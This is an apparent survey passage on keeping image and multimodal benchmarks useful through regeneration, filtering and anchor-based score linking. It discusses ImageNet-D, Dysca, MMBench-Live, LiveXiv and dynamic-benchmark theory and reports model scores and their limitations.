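Zhang and colleagues argue that generating test images is cheaper than photographing objects and allows more variety. Collecting ObjectNet's photographs took 5,982 workers, while adding a class or background to ImageNet-D takes only a new word in the prompt. Their pipeline works with any generator that follows text, and they expect it to produce more varied and more challenging images as generators improve. The increase in difficulty is doubtful, because CLIP recognised about 94% of the unfiltered pictures and a better generator might draw the objects more clearly.

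*Dysca* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also automates the questions and answers. Its program picks a subject, an attribute, a background and a style from prepared lists, such as a white kettle on a lawn in the style of a phone photograph, and turns them into a prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Since the prompt states what the picture should show, the program can use fixed rules to write the questions. These might ask a model to pick which of four objects is in the picture, say whether the kettle is yellow, or describe the scene. The released version has 617,000 questions about 289,000 images in 51 styles, and the program can produce more.

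GLM-4V, the best of the 26 multimodal models, scored 82.09%, and the team concluded that all current models still struggled. But that score averages three question formats. In the free-form questions, a program measures how closely the model's description matches the prompt, so an accurate description in different words loses points. On the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, GLM-4V averaged about 96% and 95% across the 20 subtasks. Two of the three formats were close to saturation on release, even though every image was new.

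Dysca's quality checks may have contributed to this. They removed nearly 40% of the samples, including questions that the six best models got wrong. Dysca reports that almost all of the questions removed for that reason were faulty, but this filter would also have removed any sound question that was too hard for those models. That is the opposite of adversarial filtering, which removes questions that models get right.

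The Dysca paper compares its model rankings with those from three existing benchmarks to test whether generated images rank models as real ones do. The rank correlation was 0.90 with OCRBench, 0.70 with MMBench and 0.46 with SeedBench-2, where 1 means the same order. Using only Dysca's realistic images raised the correlation with SeedBench-2 to 0.64. These correlations seem to rest on very few models, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five gives exactly 0.90.

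### What happens when a benchmark gets a new factor?

Dysca offers a direct comparison, because the team also tested its models on altered versions of the images. One version added corruptions such as noise and blur, and another had a wrong answer printed on the picture. The table shows the overall scores (%):

| Model | Unaltered | Corrupted | Wrong answer printed on the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
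| GLM-4V | 82.09 | 81.95 | 52.09 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.79 | 77.12 | 61.05 |
| GPT-4o | 75.69 | 75.52 | 56.34 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 74.09 | 72.85 | 72.85 |

Corruption barely affected the scores, partly because the team had left out the corruptions that people also failed on. Printed words lowered GLM-4V's score by 30 points and moved it from first place to behind 14 other models. mPLUG-Owl2 seems almost unaffected, but its scores under the two alterations are identical to two decimal places, so one may be a copying error.

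A new factor can thus reopen a large gap on images that models otherwise handle well, but the new scores measure a different ability. GLM-4V did not become worse at recognising kettles, and its errors on the printed images are weak evidence of how much room for improvement remained on the original task.

### Benchmarks that were regenerated and scored again

No one seems to have published a second edition of ImageNet-D, PUG: ImageNet or LAION-C with scores for the same models as the first. The nearest example is a new version of MMBench, the multiple-choice test of visual perception and reasoning that Saxena and colleagues used in their distortion study.

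Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MMBench-Live*, built a pipeline that replaces MMBench's images and questions but keeps its tasks:

1. Language models describe each task and the visual features that recur in its images, such as maps in questions about direction.
2. The pipeline collects recent images from the web. Another model judges whether they suit the task, and if fewer than seven of the first ten do, it rewrites the search query.
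3. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash write questions and answers, each with a plan for deriving the answer from the image.
4. Separate vision tools carry out the plan. A language model that can't see the image must then reach the same answer from the tools' output.

An update takes one to two hours and costs about $30. The new version has 5,900 questions. Six models ranked in roughly the same order on it as on the original MMBench, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The correlation for individual skills was only 0.43, so the new version is a much less reliable substitute for the original for identifying a particular model's weaknesses. The main comparison reports ranks and correlations but not the change in accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the update restored any headroom.

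The team also rebuilt the benchmark with Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL in place of the GPT models. That gives two regenerated versions with published scores (%):

| Model | Built with GPT | Built with Qwen | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.10 | 79.97 | −3.13 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 83.04 | 80.81 | −2.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.41 | 82.45 | +2.04 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 77.18 | 74.30 | −2.88 |
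| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.83 | 72.05 | −2.78 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 73.85 | 70.73 | −3.12 |

When the model used to build the benchmark changed, five models lost between 2 and 3 points, while Qwen3-VL gained 2 and moved from third place to first. The overall order remained similar, as Liu and colleagues emphasise. The most likely explanation for Qwen3-VL's gain is that it does better on questions that a Qwen3-VL model helped to build. Regenerating a benchmark with a newer model could therefore make that model's family appear to have improved.

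The update had little measurable memorisation to remove. The test checks whether a model is more confident about a question's original wording than about a paraphrase. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5-VL's confidence was 0.0118 higher for the original wording on MMBench and 0.0060 higher on the new version. Qwen2.5-VL had almost certainly never seen the new questions, because they were written by language models released later, so about half of the small effect on MMBench is probably not memorisation. The test covers only the wording, so it can't show whether the model had memorised the images.

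*LiveXiv* (Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on newly generated questions. Its pipeline uses GPT-4o to write questions about figures and tables in newly posted scientific papers. It drops about 30% of them because a text-only model can answer them without the image, and also drops those whose answers Claude Sonnet disputes. The first version had 16,328 questions from 250 papers. The distribution of difficulty, measured by how many models answered each question correctly, stayed stable over later versions. This makes the versions easier to compare, but it also means the new questions did not become harder as models improved.

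Claude came first on the original version, with 75.4% on figures and 83.5% on tables, against 66.6% and 62.1% for the runner-up, Qwen2-VL. Shabtay and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's role in filtering the questions may have favoured it. The ranking did not change when they had Claude write the questions and GPT-4o check them. Evidently, helping to build a benchmark does not always change which model ranks first, particularly when one model is far ahead.

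Raising the difficulty can also narrow the gaps between models. *KBE-DME* (2025) expanded two sets of visual questions in several steps and tested five multimodal models after each step. The questions became harder, as intended, but the models' scores moved closer together. Lower scores alone therefore don't make a benchmark better at ranking models, since a harder version can leave them clustered at lower scores instead of near the top.

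Text benchmarks don't offer stronger evidence that regeneration slows saturation. Question templates make regeneration easy, but the templated benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied did not differ significantly from the rest in saturation. Their comparison doesn't show how many of the templated benchmarks received new questions. LiveBench regularly gets new questions, and its top models were still nearly tied.

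### A public generator is also a training set

Anyone who can generate new test images can also generate training images. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on easy generated images, which raised its ImageNet-D score from 8.6% to 27.86%. That was higher than the score of any CLIP model in the release paper, although the ResNet-18 scored only 56.56% on ImageNet. The comparison favors the ResNet-18 because CLIP models were used to help select the test images.

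Zhang and colleagues interpret the result more favourably. The network also scored 1.3 points higher on ObjectNet than one trained on extra ImageNet photographs, so it had learned something useful beyond the generator's style. But its gain on ObjectNet was only about a quarter as large as its gain on ImageNet-D, so most of the ImageNet-D improvement was probably specific to images from that generator.

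Fine-tuning ViT-H on LAION-C's distortions had a similar effect. Li and colleagues used more than 336,000 distorted photographs from the ImageNet training set. The table shows accuracy (%), and the last column gives the share of the original errors that disappeared:

| Distortion | Before | After | Errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 65% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 87% |
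| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 89% |
| Luminance | 88.2 | 97.8 | 81% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 71% |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 57% |

Training removed between 65% and 89% of ViT-H's errors on four of the six distortions, although none of the training photographs were in the benchmark. The shares for the other two, shapes and stickers, are uncertain because the paper gives inconsistent starting scores. ViT-H had learned the distortions rather than the test items, so newly distorted photographs would not have made the benchmark hard again. The team suspects that the network relied on cues that people would not use, and it doesn't recommend such training for making models robust.

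Training a model on images from a benchmark's generator doesn't always make the benchmark easier for it. Bordes and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 250,000 rendered scenes, but its left-right accuracy on PUG: SPAR stayed near chance. Using a million scenes did no better (50.16% with one animal). A different training method might succeed.

Benchmark makers could publish the software but hold back some of the objects or backgrounds. Bordes and colleagues' experiment with rendered animals suggests that this would keep the benchmark somewhat difficult. When they trained a ResNet-50 on images with 50 backgrounds, it classified more than 99% of those images correctly but only 80% of images with unseen backgrounds. It did considerably worse on unseen backgrounds when it trained on only 30. Holding back data would help less as developers trained on more varied scenes, and hidden test data hasn't clearly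 helped text benchmarks.

### How many rounds of progress are assured?

Researchers in language processing have previously refiltered benchmarks with each new generation of models. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform where people write examples to fool the best current model. Each round starts from a newer model, and developers can use the collected examples for both testing and training. The aim is a cycle in which better models lead to harder examples, which in turn lead to better models.

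Examples that fool a model also take more work to collect as models improve. In the later rounds of ANLI, a language-inference dataset collected in this way, fewer than one in ten attempts produced a verified model error. In a reading-comprehension project called "Beat the AI", valid examples took longer to write against stronger models, and people scored lower on the resulting questions. The same would probably happen with images, because a better surrogate gets fewer of the generated pictures wrong.

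Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analysed this cycle mathematically. Each round of their model has three steps:

1. Developers train a model on the current data and achieve an error rate of at most ε.
2. Annotators find the cases that this model gets wrong.
3. The organisers mix those cases with the starting data and the errors from earlier rounds, in equal parts. The mixture becomes the data for the next round.

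The final classifier takes a majority vote of all the models. The analysis assumes that a perfect classifier exists, that annotators find a representative selection of a model's errors, and that there is enough data. It covers only yes-or-no classification, although the authors expect the main arguments to hold for more classes.

If developers could train without error (ε = 0), three rounds would give a perfect classifier. Each model would correctly classify every example its predecessors got wrong, so at most one of the three would be wrong on any example, and the other two would outvote it.

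When training errors are small, three rounds reduce the error from ε to the order of ε². The argument is simplest when the starting data match the cases of interest, so that the first model is wrong on at most a share ε of them. Those errors make up half of the second model's training data, so the second model gets at most a share 2ε of them wrong, and both models are wrong on at most 2ε² of all cases. The same reasoning gives at most 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. The majority vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, so its error is at most 11ε², or 0.11% if ε is 1%.

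Adding more rounds doesn't guarantee improvement. As the mixture grows, each old set of errors becomes a smaller part of it, so a later model can repeat those errors while staying within the permitted error rate. Shirali and colleagues proved that for any number of rounds, there are cases in which the vote's error remains at least ε²/8. This is a worst-case result and doesn't rule out further progress in practice.

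They therefore simulated the process with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and SNLI, a language dataset. They kept only examples that an initial model had classified correctly, so perfect accuracy was possible. Across 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the average error levelled off above zero. On CIFAR-10, runs that did well early tended to stay ahead, and more rounds did not help the others catch up.

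A more complicated design with a better guarantee runs the three-round process three times, and each new run also focuses on the errors left by earlier runs. This reduces the error to the order of ε³ but takes nine rounds of training. Both guarantees concern whether collecting data leads to better models, so they don't directly show how long a benchmark can rank models. A benchmark could keep distinguishing between models long after its data had stopped improving them.

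The result on label noise is more relevant to image benchmarks. If a share δ of the labels is random and δ is larger than ε, the randomly labeled examples make up a substantial part of the later data. Annotators keep finding "errors" in these examples because no model can predict a random label. Filtering similarly concentrated the wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard.

Generated images would have the same problem, and people would have to remove a larger share of the filtered set as models improved. If 1% of the generated images fail to show the intended object, they make up about 17% of the filtered set when the surrogate misclassifies 5% of the valid images, but about half when a better surrogate misclassifies only 1%.

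### What does each new version cost?

Rendering or generating images often costs less than checking them. A newly filtered batch for ImageNet-D would need the same human checks as the first version. MMBench-Live's $30 seems to cover only the automated steps. People then checked the answers to a random 10% of the images for each task, three times over, and found 96.06% correct.

A 4% error rate has little effect while the best model scores 83%, but a large one near the ceiling. Differences in error rate also make versions harder to compare. If 96% of the reference answers are correct in one version and 94% in the next, every strong model may lose about 2 points without having changed. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for robots and simulated agents, predicts that automated checks will handle solvability and consistency while people approve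 or reject each update. It also recommends keeping fixed snapshots, a rolling bank of test items and explicit rules for retiring old ones.

### Linking the versions

If two versions of a benchmark share no images, a fall from 80% to 70% between them could mean a weaker model or a harder test. One solution is to keep some of the same images, called anchors, in every version. If two models score the same on the anchors but 10 points apart on their respective versions, the versions probably differ in difficulty. This requires enough anchors, since with 500 images and scores around 70%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.9 points. The anchors also need to be replaced occasionally, because the images that stay longest are the most likely to end up in training data.

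The alternative is to test some of the same models on both versions. Shabtay and colleagues did this with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It gives each model a skill θ and each question a difficulty β, and sets

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

Suppose all the questions in the old version have a difficulty of 0. An anchor model with a skill of 1 should then score 73%. If it scores 50% on the new version, the new questions have a difficulty of 1. A second model with a skill of 2 scored 88% on the old version, so its expected score on the new one can be calculated as 73% without running it again.

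The team took a few old questions, ranging from easy to hard, and chose as an anchor for each the model whose chance of answering correctly was closest to 50%, since its answers are the most informative about questions of that difficulty. Retesting three to five of the 19 models was usually enough to predict the others' overall scores and the ranking, which cut the number of model runs by 75% to 85%. Predictions were less accurate for single scientific fields, which had fewer questions. The method also gives estimates for commercial models that are no longer available.

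These links fail if the new version is harder for some models than for others. Qwen3-VL would have been a bad anchor between the two versions of MMBench-Live. It scored higher on the Qwen-built version while the other five models scored lower on it, so using Qwen3-VL as the anchor would have made that version seem easier. A surrogate model would be just as misleading on a freshly filtered set, because the filter removes the images that the surrogate gets right. For ImageNet-D, several open models from different families that were not used in the filtering would be a safer choice.

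Scores are hardest to link between versions of a benchmark when the new version adds a factor, such as printed words in the images. The Rasch model assumes that one skill explains all of a model's answers, but printed words lowered GLM-4V's score on Dysca by 30 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 17, and no single change in difficulty accounts for both drops. Benchmark makers who add a factor can still link scores on the original kind of image, but they have to score the new images separately.
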